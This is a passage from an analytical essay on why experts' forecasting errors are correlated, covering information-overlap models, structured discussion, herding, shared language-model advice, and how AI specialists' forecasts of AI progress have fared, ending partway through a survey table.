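The coin game showed that separate information doesn't guarantee independent errors. Satopää (2014), working with Robin Pemantle and Lyle Ungar, turned this idea into the partial-information model, on which the bias–information–noise model builds. It describes forecasters by how much information each has and how much of it overlaps. In its basic form there is no bias or noise, so c is simply the information that two forecasters share, and setting δ to zero in the earlier formula gives:

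error correlation on the hidden scale = (1 − 2γ + c) / (1 − γ)

If two forecasters have the same quarter of all the information about an event that initially seems 50% likely, their errors are identical and ρ is 1. If they have different quarters, c is zero, but ρ is still 0.67 because neither has the remaining half.

If both say 70% and have the same information, the second forecast adds nothing and the best combined forecast is 70%. If their information doesn't overlap, each has separate grounds for thinking the event likely, and the best combined forecast is 90%. In the calculation, each 70% reflects evidence worth 0.52 × √0.75 = 0.45. The two add up to 0.91, and half the information is still missing, so the probability is Φ(0.91/√0.5), or 90%.

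The less information forecasters share, the more their average forecast understates what they know between them. Extremizing corrects for this by moving the average closer to 0% or 100%. Forecasters had done this for years as a rule of thumb before Satopää showed that the best adjustment depends on how much information they share.

In practice, the overlap is difficult to measure because the estimates for different pairs of forecasters must be consistent with one another. For example, two people can't each have 60% of all the information and share none of it. The number of such constraints grows quickly with the size of the group. Satopää and colleagues avoided the problem in 2021 by treating all forecasters in a group alike, and wrote that it was not yet clear how to estimate the full pattern of overlaps. For now, the model is better for explaining how shared information produces correlated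 errors than for measuring how much information real forecasters share.

### Does discussion make errors more correlated?

Discussion could make a group more accurate by spreading information, or less accurate by spreading one person's mistake. Another team in the IARPA tournament tested this with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate).

Participants first research a question and answer it alone, giving a lowest plausible probability, a highest plausible probability and a best estimate. They then see the others' answers and discuss their reasons with a facilitator's help, without trying to reach a consensus. Each participant then gives a second estimate privately and anonymously, and the analyst combines these estimates mathematically.

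*The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, describes four years of data from 150 people who each answered at least one question in both rounds, usually in groups of about ten. The participants ranged from self-taught enthusiasts to intelligence analysts. The 155 questions included whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. Nobody answered more than 96 questions, and only eight people took part every year.

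The researchers measured dependence by the average correlation between group members' forecasts, conditional on the outcomes. This in effect compares forecasts separately among events that happened and events that didn't. Within either set, every error is the forecast minus the same number, so the correlation between two people's forecasts equals the correlation between their errors.

This measure avoids part of the problem with perfect forecasters. The physicians who judged patients with the same 70% chance of survival had an error correlation of 0.95, but this measure would give zero because their mistakes in estimating that chance were independent. But it still counts some shared knowledge as dependence. Suppose half the events have a 20% chance and half an 80% chance, and two forecasters estimate those chances with independent errors of about 10 percentage points. Among the events that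 happen, their forecasts have a correlation of 0.85 because both can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

Hanea, Burgman and colleagues report that dependence between participants was "effectively the same" before and after discussion. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2018), who made the measurements, call the loss of independence "relatively modest" in *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* and conclude that better group accuracy made up for it. Both descriptions concern only the change in dependence, so neither establishes whether participants were fairly independent or highly correlated before discussion.

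A loss of independence is worth accepting only if individuals improve enough to offset it. If ρ stays the same, the squared error of the group's average falls by the same percentage as that of its members. If discussion raises ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 in a group of ten, the average's squared error rises from 46% to 55% of one person's, so individuals must cut their squared error by about 16% for the group to break even. A modest rise in correlation is easy to offset if people learn something useful from each other, but not if they merely move towards the group's opinion.

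Most participants had better Brier scores after discussion, and those who posted more comments and shared more links tended to be more accurate. But no group answered twice without talking, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question again. The most active participants may also have been the most motivated, and might have done well anyway.

Participants also gave narrower ranges after the discussion, but this greater confidence doesn't imply greater accuracy. Among people who had answered at least 20 questions, the width of a person's ranges was not reliably related to their Brier score.

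The protocol as a whole did well when Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) compared it with an equally weighted average and a prediction market in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*. They credit discussion with clearing up ambiguous wording and spreading knowledge. Some of their results were not statistically significant, and they acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect important effects.

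I think the IDEA results are good evidence against a strong fear of discussion, at least when people give their final answers privately. They are much weaker evidence about meetings where a group must agree on one answer.

### What about working intelligence analysts?

Intelligence analysts answer questions similar to those tournament forecasters answer, but under different conditions. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues caution that their findings might not hold where people seek status or guard information, both of which are plausible in an intelligence agency.

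The available kinds of study don't measure how correlated intelligence analysts' errors are. Mandel and Barnes (2014) studied the accuracy of forecasts in Canadian strategic intelligence. A record of finished assessments can show how accurate an agency is, but if there is only one agreed forecast per question, there is no second analyst's error to compare it with. Marcoci and colleagues (2019) examined agreement between raters, which is a form of judgement correlation. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) came closer by studying the pooling of analysts' judgements, but a gain from pooling gives a value of ρ only for a simple average. If the method also reweights the analysts or corrects their probabilities, the gain combines several improvements.

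An agency could estimate ρ itself if it kept analysts' separate forecasts from before they agreed on a joint one. It would need only the analysts' average Brier score and the average dispersion of their forecasts on a question, with N − 1 as the divisor:

ρ = 1 − dispersion / average Brier score

Suppose analysts have an average Brier score of 0.15, and their forecasts on a question typically have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The dispersion is 0.15², or 0.0225, which is 15% of the Brier score, so the error correlation ρ is 0.85. If the standard deviation were 25 points, ρ would be 0.58.

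The correlation between intelligence analysts' errors could be high because colleagues in the same agency read many of the same classified reports, often have similar training and review each other's drafts. In the bias–information–noise model, this should make c larger through both shared information and shared noise. But secrecy can keep some analysts from seeing what others know, which would reduce the overlap. Estimating the size of either effect would require data.

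### Many reports, one source

The October 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons illustrates how shared noise can go unnoticed. It stated that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme with mobile production plants. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found neither.

A presidential commission investigated the failure and reported in 2005 that nearly all the intelligence on the mobile plants had come from one man, an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball, who had made up his story. German intelligence had interviewed him and passed on the results, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency had circulated about a hundred reports based on them. The commission also criticised the daily briefings for senior officials because their repetition gave the impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources.

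Suppose a report of a mobile plant is twice as likely to appear if the plants exist as if they don't. Ten independent reports would multiply the odds that the plants exist by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, but ten reports that repeat one man's claim should multiply the odds by only 2. An analyst who doesn't know that the ten reports share a source can become almost certain because of one unreliable witness. Other analysts who read the same reports will probably reach the same conclusion, and their agreement will look like further confirmation.

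The case illustrates a mechanism, but it can't be used to calculate how correlated analysts' errors usually are, because it concerns a single assessment that became famous for being wrong.

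## Why do experts err together, and does a new subject change it?

Experts err together mainly because they rely on the same evidence, as the intelligence analysts who trusted Curveball's story did. Copying each other seems to matter less. Professional forecasters have reasons both to stay close to their colleagues' forecasts and to stand out, and most tests find the tendency to stand out at least as strong. A new subject could make errors more correlated, because experts have less evidence to disagree about, or less correlated, because they lack an agreed way to interpret it.

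### How the same evidence produces similar judgements

Broomell and Budescu developed a mathematical model of why two experts' judgements resemble each other. Every expert in the model sees the same cues, which are pieces of evidence in numerical form, such as medical test results or a company's past sales. Each expert gives every cue a weight, adds up the weighted cues and makes some random mistakes:

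judgement = (weight 1 × cue 1) + … + (weight N × cue N) + noise

The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1. Noise covers misread cues and careless weighting, and one expert's noise is unrelated to another's.

Two experts may agree because they weight the cues similarly, or because the cues are correlated. If a country's factories and shops tend to boom at the same time, an economist who watches the factories and one who watches the shops will make similar forecasts.

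In the simplest version, every cue has a variance of 1, every pair of cues has the same correlation c, and the two experts are equally noisy and equally selective. Then:

judgement correlation = [c + (1 − c)(1/N + (N − 1)wv)] / {[c + (1 − c)(1/N + (N − 1)v)] × (1 + d)}

Here v is the variance of one expert's weights, w is the correlation between the two experts' weights, and d is the noise-to-signal ratio (the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the weighted cues). The numerator is the covariance between the two judgements, and the denominator is the variance of one judgement.

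Suppose two experts use the same five cues, with a weight variance of 0.05, uncorrelated weights and a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.25. One might put 60% of the weight on the first cue and 10% on each of the others, while the second might put 20% on the first, 59% on the second and 7% on each of the rest. If the correlation between cues is 0.3, the correlation between the experts' judgements is 0.44/0.725 = 0.61. If the correlation between cues is 0.7, the experts' judgements have a correlation of 0.76/1.025 = 0.74, although the two still weight the evidence quite differently.

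The next table changes one parameter at a time, starting from the correlation of 0.61.

| Parameter | What it describes | Change | New judgement correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | How closely the cues move together | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.74 |
| w | How similarly the experts weight the cues | 0 to 0.5 | 0.70 |
| v | How selective each expert is (0 if all cues count equally) | 0.05 to 0.02 | 0.71 |
| d | How noisy each expert is | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.51 |
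| N | How many cues there are | 5 to 10 | 0.43 |

The last row conflicts with Broomell and Budescu's statement that more cues raise the correlation. Under their formula, more cues lower it whenever the weight variance stays fixed and the experts' weights differ, because each expert then ignores a larger part of the evidence. Their statement can hold if experts become less selective as cues are added. For example, if experts weight cues in proportion to each cue's rank, going from five cues to ten raises the correlation from 0.75 to 0.76.

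Over most realistic values, the correlation between cues affects agreement among experts more than the experts' weights do. Broomell and Budescu simulated four groups of 1,000 experts, each group weighting eight cues in its own way, and found that differences in weighting had little effect on agreement. This suggests that someone who wants a varied panel should look for experts who use different evidence, not just experts who interpret the same evidence differently.

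### A test on baseball experts

Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 self-described baseball experts, who judged the value of unnamed players from four or five statistics. Each expert rated 40 players, and a few days later rated 20 of them again along with 20 new ones. The researchers used the repeated ratings to measure how noisy each expert's ratings were. They also estimated the weights from the ratings and calculated the correlation the model implied.

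| Group | Cues | Correlation between cues | Predicted judgement correlation | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The model put the four groups in the right order, and its predictions for individual pairs missed by an average of 0.08. The correlation between cues alone would not have given the right order, because group 2 had less correlated cues than group 1 but agreed more.

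The test was not very demanding, because the weights and noise came from the same ratings whose correlation the model then predicted. The result mainly shows that a weighted sum describes these experts' judgements well. Each group also had only three to five people.

### What if the evidence misleads everyone?

Broomell and Budescu's formula gives the correlation between experts' judgements but doesn't include the true value, so it can't show whether experts agree because their cues are accurate or because the same cues mislead them all.

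The difference can be calculated by treating each cue as the sum of a part common to all five cues and a part peculiar to that cue. In the example with a cue correlation of 0.7, the common part has a variance of 0.7. If the common part is the truth, the error correlation ρ is only 0.18, because the only errors the experts share come from the small peculiarities of the cues. If half of the common variance is truth and the other half is a misleading influence on every cue, ρ is 0.61. The judgement correlation is 0.74 in both cases, but ten experts are equivalent to 3.8 independent ones in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

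A higher correlation between cues can make experts' errors less correlated if what the cues share is the truth. In that case, raising the cue correlation from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the judgement correlation from 0.61 to 0.74 but lowers the error correlation ρ from 0.33 to 0.18, because cues that reflect the truth more closely leave less shared error. So the factors that the model ranks highest for making experts agree are not necessarily the ones that most make them err together.

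The model also assumes that experts are unbiased on average, though Broomell and Budescu note that it could allow for bias. It leaves out shared noise, such as a false news story that all the experts read but that isn't among the listed cues. It also leaves out private evidence, which would make experts less alike. The experts never see each other's answers, so they can neither copy each other nor try to be different.

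### Do professional forecasters copy each other?

Forecasters who care about their careers may not report exactly what they believe. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares two theories of how they might behave.

In the first theory, forecasters want clients to think they are well informed. A forecast far from what everyone already expected is more likely to turn out badly wrong and make its author look ignorant. If clients take forecasts at face value, forecasters therefore move theirs towards that expectation. If clients anticipate this, the forecasts are no longer biased towards it, but they become vaguer.

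In the second theory, forecasters compete in a contest that only the most accurate one wins. A forecast close to everyone else's rarely wins, because when it is right, many rivals are right too. Forecasters therefore have an incentive to exaggerate any difference between their own view and the common one.

The two kinds of behaviour have opposite effects on ρ. The next table shows a panel of 20 forecasters who share public information with an error variance of 0.25 and each have private information with an error variance of 1. A forecaster minimises squared error by giving the private information a weight of 20%.

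| Weight on private information | ρ | One forecaster's squared error | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (staying close to the others) | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 20% (honest forecast) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 40% (exaggerating the difference) | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

When forecasters exaggerate, their individual forecasts become less accurate, but the average becomes much more accurate. The exaggeration partly corrects the excess weight that an average of honest forecasts gives to public information.

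That benefit depends on forecasters exaggerating something they know. If they instead add random amounts to honest forecasts to attract attention, ρ also falls, but the average gets slightly worse. For instance, random additions with a variance of 0.2 would lower ρ from 0.80 to 0.40 and raise the average's squared error from 0.16 to 0.17.

### Evidence of imitation and differentiation

Economists say forecasters are herding when they imitate each other and anti-herding when they deliberately make their forecasts different. Both are hard to detect, because forecasters who read the same news will make similar forecasts without looking at each other's.

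*Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?* (Clements, 2018) showed that common tests can find herding where none exists. Many tests check whether forecasters who are far from the average later move towards it. But if someone's forecast is unusually high because of a random mistake, the next one will probably be closer to the average even if that person ignores everyone else. Similarly, when forecasters who update only occasionally catch up with the news, they move towards colleagues who had already reacted to it.

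Clements then applied the tests to growth and inflation forecasts in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1981 to 2013. Overall, the results did not support herding. He concluded that the forecasts differed mainly because of forecasters' individual quirks, or because forecasters had private information and none of them could observe the economy's true state.

This bears on why Diebold and colleagues found high error correlations in the same survey. If its members weren't copying each other, most of the correlation must come from common information and common shocks. The survey publishes forecasts without names, which favours honesty because members have less reason to worry about their reputations. Some may still submit forecasts they have already published elsewhere.

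Currency forecasters publish under their employers' names. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt studied forecasts for nine currencies against the US dollar, with data up to 2024. Most of the forecasts came from investment banks, and each currency typically had 40 to 50 forecasters. Tests based on forecast revisions pointed to herding in 86% of cases when the tests used the current average forecast, but in only 44% when they used an earlier one. The second version is probably the better test of imitation, because forecasters can copy an average only after they have seen it.

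Tests based on forecast errors gave different results. If a forecaster honestly reports an above-average forecast, the true value should be above it about as often as below it, but if the forecaster exaggerated, the true value should usually be lower. In a related test, Allayioti and Garratt found neither herding nor anti-herding in 51% of cases, and more anti-herding than herding in the rest. They also found that forecasters overreacted to new information in all nine currencies when forecasting six months ahead, but in only one when forecasting a month ahead. They conclude that most differences between forecasters come from differing views, noise and individual errors.

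Lobo also found anti-herding in forecasts of a US manufacturing index based on a survey of purchasing managers. He suggests that forecasters gain from being the best on a single occasion as well as from being accurate overall, which fits the contest theory.

Company analysts may be an exception. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* tested for herding using brokerage mergers, which changed how many analysts followed a company. The paper's theory predicts that adding forecasters will bring forecasts closer together if analysts want to resemble each other, and spread them out if analysts want to be different. The results supported the view that analysts have an incentive to herd. This approach avoids some of the problems Clements described, but a merger can also change which analysts remain and how much research they do, and either change could affect the spread of forecasts.

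Together, these studies make it unlikely that imitation explains most of the correlation among professional forecasters. They don't provide a correction to ρ, because they test whether forecasters shift their forecasts, not how much shared error would remain if they stopped.

### Two arguments about new subjects

One argument is that a new subject makes experts' errors more correlated. They have few past cases to work from, and often only a handful of published models and data series. If they all rely on the same few indicators, their judgements should agree more closely under the model above. Raising the cue correlation from 0.3 to 0.7 and the weight correlation from 0 to 0.5 increases the judgement correlation in the example from 0.61 to 0.77. An error in a widely used model or data series would also mislead most of the experts at once.

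Economic forecasts offer some support for this. In the US survey of the 1970s, ρ was higher for forecasts a year ahead than for forecasts of the current quarter, probably because forecasters mostly lack the same information about the more distant future. Forecasts about a new technology may be similar, since no expert has private information about discoveries nobody has made yet.

The opposing argument is that experts on a new subject have no settled method and rarely learn whether they were right. One might extrapolate a trend while another relies on a historical analogy, and neither gets the feedback that lets forecasters in an established field identify and abandon failed approaches. If the noise-to-signal ratio in the last example also rises from 0.25 to 1, the judgement correlation falls from 0.77 to 0.48, below its starting value of 0.61.

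The two arguments are compatible because one concerns shared error and the other private error. In the earlier example where half of what the cues have in common is misleading, raising the noise-to-signal ratio from 0.25 to 1 lowers ρ from 0.61 to 0.32. But the covariance between two experts' errors stays at 0.41, so the average of a hundred experts is no more accurate than before. A lower ρ on a new subject could therefore mean only that individual experts are less reliable.

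Allayioti and Garratt tested a wide range of uncertainty measures and found that they explained little of the herding or anti-herding in currency forecasts, even though uncertainty gives experts a reason to trust their colleagues. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, participants reported to evaluators who judged how well informed they were. Participants were more likely to report truthfully when the right answer was more uncertain. The reputation theory predicts this, since a surprising report does less damage to a reputation when nobody has a firm expectation to compare it with.

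Neither study involved a truly new subject. Currency forecasters receive feedback every month even in a crisis, and participants in an experiment know the rules of the game. The studies give a reason to doubt that novelty automatically leads to imitation, but they support little beyond that.

### Analysts of high-technology companies

Barron, Byard and colleagues (2002) provide more direct evidence in *High‐Technology Intangibles and Analysts’ Forecasts*. Using a measure like the one described earlier for company analysts, they found that analysts' errors in forecasting earnings were less correlated for companies with more intangible assets, such as the results of research and development.

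The association remained after the researchers controlled for analysts' uncertainty about a company's earnings. Errors were also less correlated for high-technology manufacturers, and these companies' relatively high research spending explained the difference.

Barron and colleagues think this happens because analysts rely more on their own information when a company's accounts are less informative. Companies generally record research spending as an immediate cost, so their accounts contain little information about what the research may earn later. An analyst can try to fill the gap by talking to customers or studying the product.

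In the earlier model of analysts' information, ρ is h/(h + s), where h is the precision of public information and s is the precision of private information. For example, if public information became less precise and h fell from 4 to 1 while s stayed at 1, ρ would fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

| | h = 4, s = 1 | h = 1, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| One analyst's squared error | 0.20 | 0.50 |
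| Squared error of a 20-analyst average | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Average relative to one analyst | 81% | 53% |

The study found the same pattern. For companies with more intangible assets, analysts were more uncertain, their errors were less correlated, and the average forecast had a larger advantage over a single analyst's. The table shows that the average forecast was also less accurate for these companies, but its advantage grew because individual forecasts worsened more.

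This is good evidence that a technological subject doesn't necessarily make errors more correlated, but weaker evidence about specialists judging a technology with no track record. Companies report earnings regularly, so analysts soon learn whether their forecasts were right. Analysts also have private information to use. If novelty makes private information scarcer too, ρ may not fall. With h = 1 and s = 0.25, ρ is back at 0.8.

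So the result depends on which kind of information is missing. If little information is public but experts can learn from their own experiments or customers, their errors should be less correlated. If the relevant facts don't exist yet, all the experts will lack them, and their errors will be largely shared.

### Do experts agree less in uncertain fields?

Agreement between experts varies widely by field, according to Shanteau (2001) and Weiss and Shanteau (2003), which Broomell and Budescu cite. One might place a new subject among the fields with little agreement and expect its experts' errors to be fairly independent.

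That inference doesn't work, because these comparisons are of correlations between experts' judgements, not between their errors. Experts in an unpredictable field may disagree and still all miss the same outcome, like the experts in the earlier example who knew only the long-run average.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether agreement among experts is a sign of expertise. Einhorn (1974) treated it as necessary, although he found large differences in how expert pathologists weighted what they saw on biopsy slides. Weiss and Shanteau argued that agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient. They proposed judging experts by whether they respond differently to different cases and answer consistently when they see the same case again.

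Their measure doesn't require known answers, so researchers can use it in a new field. But it can't detect shared error, because experts who consistently apply the same faulty model, and respond sharply to changes in its inputs, would score well. Broomell and Budescu similarly criticise the measure for ignoring how closely judgements match the outcome.

### What about earlier technologies?

Forecasts of earlier technologies would be a better test, if each expert's forecast was recorded separately and the true value later became known. In the best-known case, solar panels became cheaper in the 2010s much faster than most forecasters had expected, so their errors were in the same direction.

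ρ can't be estimated reliably from a single technology, even when the forecasts clearly missed, just as it can't be from one company's earnings in one year. If a shortage had kept the price of solar panels near the average forecast, the same experts using the same methods would have had a ρ near zero.

Solar power is also famous partly because the forecasts were so wrong. Nuclear power shows the opposite error, since many plants cost far more than their planners expected. Averaging across the two technologies would largely cancel these errors and leave little sign of general pessimism about costs, but the experts on each technology could still have erred together. An ordinary correlation across many technologies would detect such shared errors, but a measure of average bias would not.

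Even several energy technologies would provide fewer independent tests than they seem to. Government subsidies and large new factories helped lower the price of solar panels, and similar forces affected wind turbines and batteries. An expert who underestimated the role of policy would probably have been wrong about all three. Whether that error would be a shared bias or a common shock is debatable, since a physicist may understand solar cells well without being able to predict an election.

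### When experts consult the same language models

Experts on any subject can now ask an AI language model to summarise the evidence or suggest a forecast. If many experts ask the same model, its mistakes may enter all their forecasts. Using models from different companies would help only if those models make different mistakes.

Developers often use a panel of language models to evaluate the output of other AI systems, hoping it will be more reliable than a single model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how independent such models are of one another. Kohli tested nine leading models from seven families on three collections of questions about how one piece of text relates to another, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Each question also had answers from 100 people.

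The nine models came from seven different families, but together they provided only about as much information as two independent votes. If the effective-number formula for averages applied to these votes, that would correspond to a ρ of about 0.44, which is within the usual range for human experts in structured elicitations.

The result may not hold for forecasting. Judging what a sentence means is different from estimating next year's inflation, and people often disagree about such sentences. When several models' answers differ from those of most human annotators, the cause may be an ambiguous question rather than a shared mistake.

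Kohli's panel also contained only models, whereas human experts can ignore a model's advice. A model's effect on human experts depends on how much they rely on it and whether it makes the same errors as they do. The first row of the next table shows a panel of a hundred experts whose shared and private error variances are both 2. In the other two rows, each expert moves a quarter of the way towards the forecast of the same language model, which is as accurate as one expert.

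| | ρ | One expert's squared error | Dispersion | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 0.50 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Model's error is unrelated to the experts' | 0.55 | 2.50 | 1.13 | 1.39 |
| Model has the experts' shared error plus its own | 0.65 | 3.25 | 1.13 | 2.14 |

In the second row, ρ rises but everyone benefits, because the model adds information that the experts lacked. In the third row, every expert becomes more accurate but the panel's average becomes slightly less accurate, because the model reduces private error and adds a new shared error.

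The third case is plausible where a model has learned mainly from the same publications the experts read. That overlap could be particularly large on a new subject with few publications. But a model may also have learned from relevant work in distant fields, and then the second case would be closer to the truth.

The dispersion falls by the same amount in both cases, so researchers can't tell from a narrower range of forecasts whether the model helped the panel. To find out, they would have to assign some experts at random to use a model, wait for the true values and compare the average covariance of errors in the two groups. Organisers of an elicitation can make a similar comparison by asking each expert for a forecast before and after consulting a model, much as the IDEA protocol does with discussion. They could also return to the average of the first forecasts if the model turned out to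 be wrong.

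## Have AI specialists' forecasts missed in the same direction?

On most questions about AI's abilities that have resolved since 2022, the typical specialist underestimated progress. But one large group of forecasters came close on several tests, the best-known scenario of very fast progress predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, and many famous predictions of early human-level AI failed. Specialists clearly share errors, but the resolved questions are too few and too similar to estimate ρ reliably.

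### Why a missed median is not a correlation

Most published results give only a group's median forecast. If the median was too low, at least half the group was too low, but the share could be 51% or 100%. The share of forecasters on the same side of the outcome, which is used to calculate the sign measure, is more informative.

Even this share means little for a single question. Suppose a very large panel's errors are normal and unbiased. If they are independent, about half the forecasts fall on each side of the truth every time. If ρ is 0.5, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The next table shows how often at least 77% of the forecasts, the share in one of the results below, would fall on the same side.

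| Error correlation ρ | How often at least 77% are on the same side |
|---|---|
| 0 | almost never |
| 0.1 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 46% |
| 0.8 | 71% |

One such split would be unlikely if errors were independent and the panel had no constant bias, but it would be unsurprising at any ρ from 0.3 to 0.8.

### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a tournament on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts in one of the subjects, and they tried both to forecast accurately and to persuade each other. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

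Four of the questions were about AI. Three were about scores on standard tests for AI systems, called benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

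The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The other two columns show the smallest possible share of each group that put the chance below 50%.

| Outcome | Experts' probability | Experts below 50%, at least | Superforecasters' probability | Superforecasters below 50%, at least |
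|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 57% | 9.3% | 81% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 50% | 7.2% | 86% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 13% | 20.1% | 60% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 83% | 2.3% | 95% |

The shares are calculated from the published figures, assuming these are averages. If the experts' average probability for the gold medal was 8.6%, at most 17% of them can have said 50% or more, because a larger group would have pulled the average above 8.6%. If the published figures are medians, we can only be certain that at least half of each group gave a probability below 50%.

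When an event happens, any probability below 100% was too low. By that standard, nearly every forecaster would have missed in the same direction, so the table uses a 50% line instead.

The same superforecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, but the actual price was $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. A general habit of underrating new technology therefore can't explain their errors on AI.

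Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, where the experts' medians were $3.50 for hydrogen and 0.60 million tonnes for carbon capture. This made them more accurate than superforecasters about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The experts' better results on AI may partly reflect enthusiasm for their own field as well as knowledge of it.

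Not all the error was shared. Across the 38 questions, the group's median forecast was more accurate than a typical participant's by about one standard deviation of the participants' scores. This large gain can't be converted to ρ because it is measured against the spread of participants' scores, not the size of their errors. Most of the questions also had nothing to do with AI.

At least some of the error was probably avoidable, because a simple rule that extended the current trend beat individual participants, and the group's median didn't reliably beat the rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that such rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, so this result may not apply to the four AI questions.

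### A standing panel of AI experts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's later project, LEAP. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists, and they answer new questions every month.

LEAP provides the best individual-level result so far. In 2025 it asked experts what score AI systems would reach by 2030 on the main tiers of FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The median expert said 75%, and only about 23% of the experts gave a central forecast of 90% or more. By September 2026 the best score was 94% (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*), so at least 77% of the experts' central forecasts for 2030 were already too low. The benchmark's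 makers corrected many faulty problems in June 2026, so scores before and after are not perfectly comparable, but that is unlikely to account for a gap this large.

In late 2025, the median expert also underestimated progress on a coding benchmark, predicting that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The question can't resolve below 33%, even if later sets of problems are harder.

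That set had only 15 problems, so the median forecast was about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader of the institute's article noted that the four best models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem but had solved three between them. Comparing one model's single correct answer with GPT-5.2's five therefore exaggerates how much AI systems as a whole had improved. Todd gives a top score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight of the 15 problems. His own forecast for 2026 was 23%, well above the experts' average but still too low.

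Another question was about the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how many hours they take a skilled person. In spring 2026 the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the record rises by more than another 18 minutes by the end of the year, the median expert's forecast will have been too low.

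Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd says most of them expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none.

Todd, a panel member, gives two reasons for his own low forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly a benchmark score can rise once it starts doubling. If other panellists reasoned the same way, the uncertainty about the trend would be close to a common shock, since nobody could know how long the acceleration would continue. The mistake about doubling would be a shared bias, because anyone could have corrected it with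 simple arithmetic.

He uses his list of forecasts to argue that almost everyone underestimated AI, so it isn't a neutral sample of questions. The institute's questions are a fairer test because it had to choose them before anyone knew the answers.

### What the panel's disagreement implies

LEAP's experts disagree a great deal. A quarter of them put the chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026, although full validation could take years. If the proof holds, both groups' forecasts were too low, but by very different amounts.

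Most questions ask each expert for a range as well as a central forecast. Murphy and colleagues combined all the ranges on a question into one distribution and found that 51% of its variance came from disagreement between experts and 49% from the experts' own stated uncertainty.

These shares allow only a conditional estimate of ρ, because nobody can measure the shared error before the answer is known. In a large panel, the disagreement is the private variance, 51 units out of 100. If the average forecast typically misses by as much as a single expert's stated uncertainty implies, the shared variance is 49 and ρ is 0.49. If it typically misses by twice as much, the shared variance is four times as large and ρ is 0.79.

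The experts' ranges are also probably too narrow. Their mean squared error is at least as large as the variance among their forecasts, even if the average forecast is exactly right, and they state slightly less uncertainty than that variance implies.

Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Recruiting from several professions may therefore reduce shared error less here than in the earlier example of academics and practitioners.

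### A survey with misses in both directions

AI Digest, a project that explains AI to the public, ran a survey at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025 in which 421 people forecast AI's progress over the coming year. About three quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half the respondents thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

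The results below are from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Respondents could also give an 80% range.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
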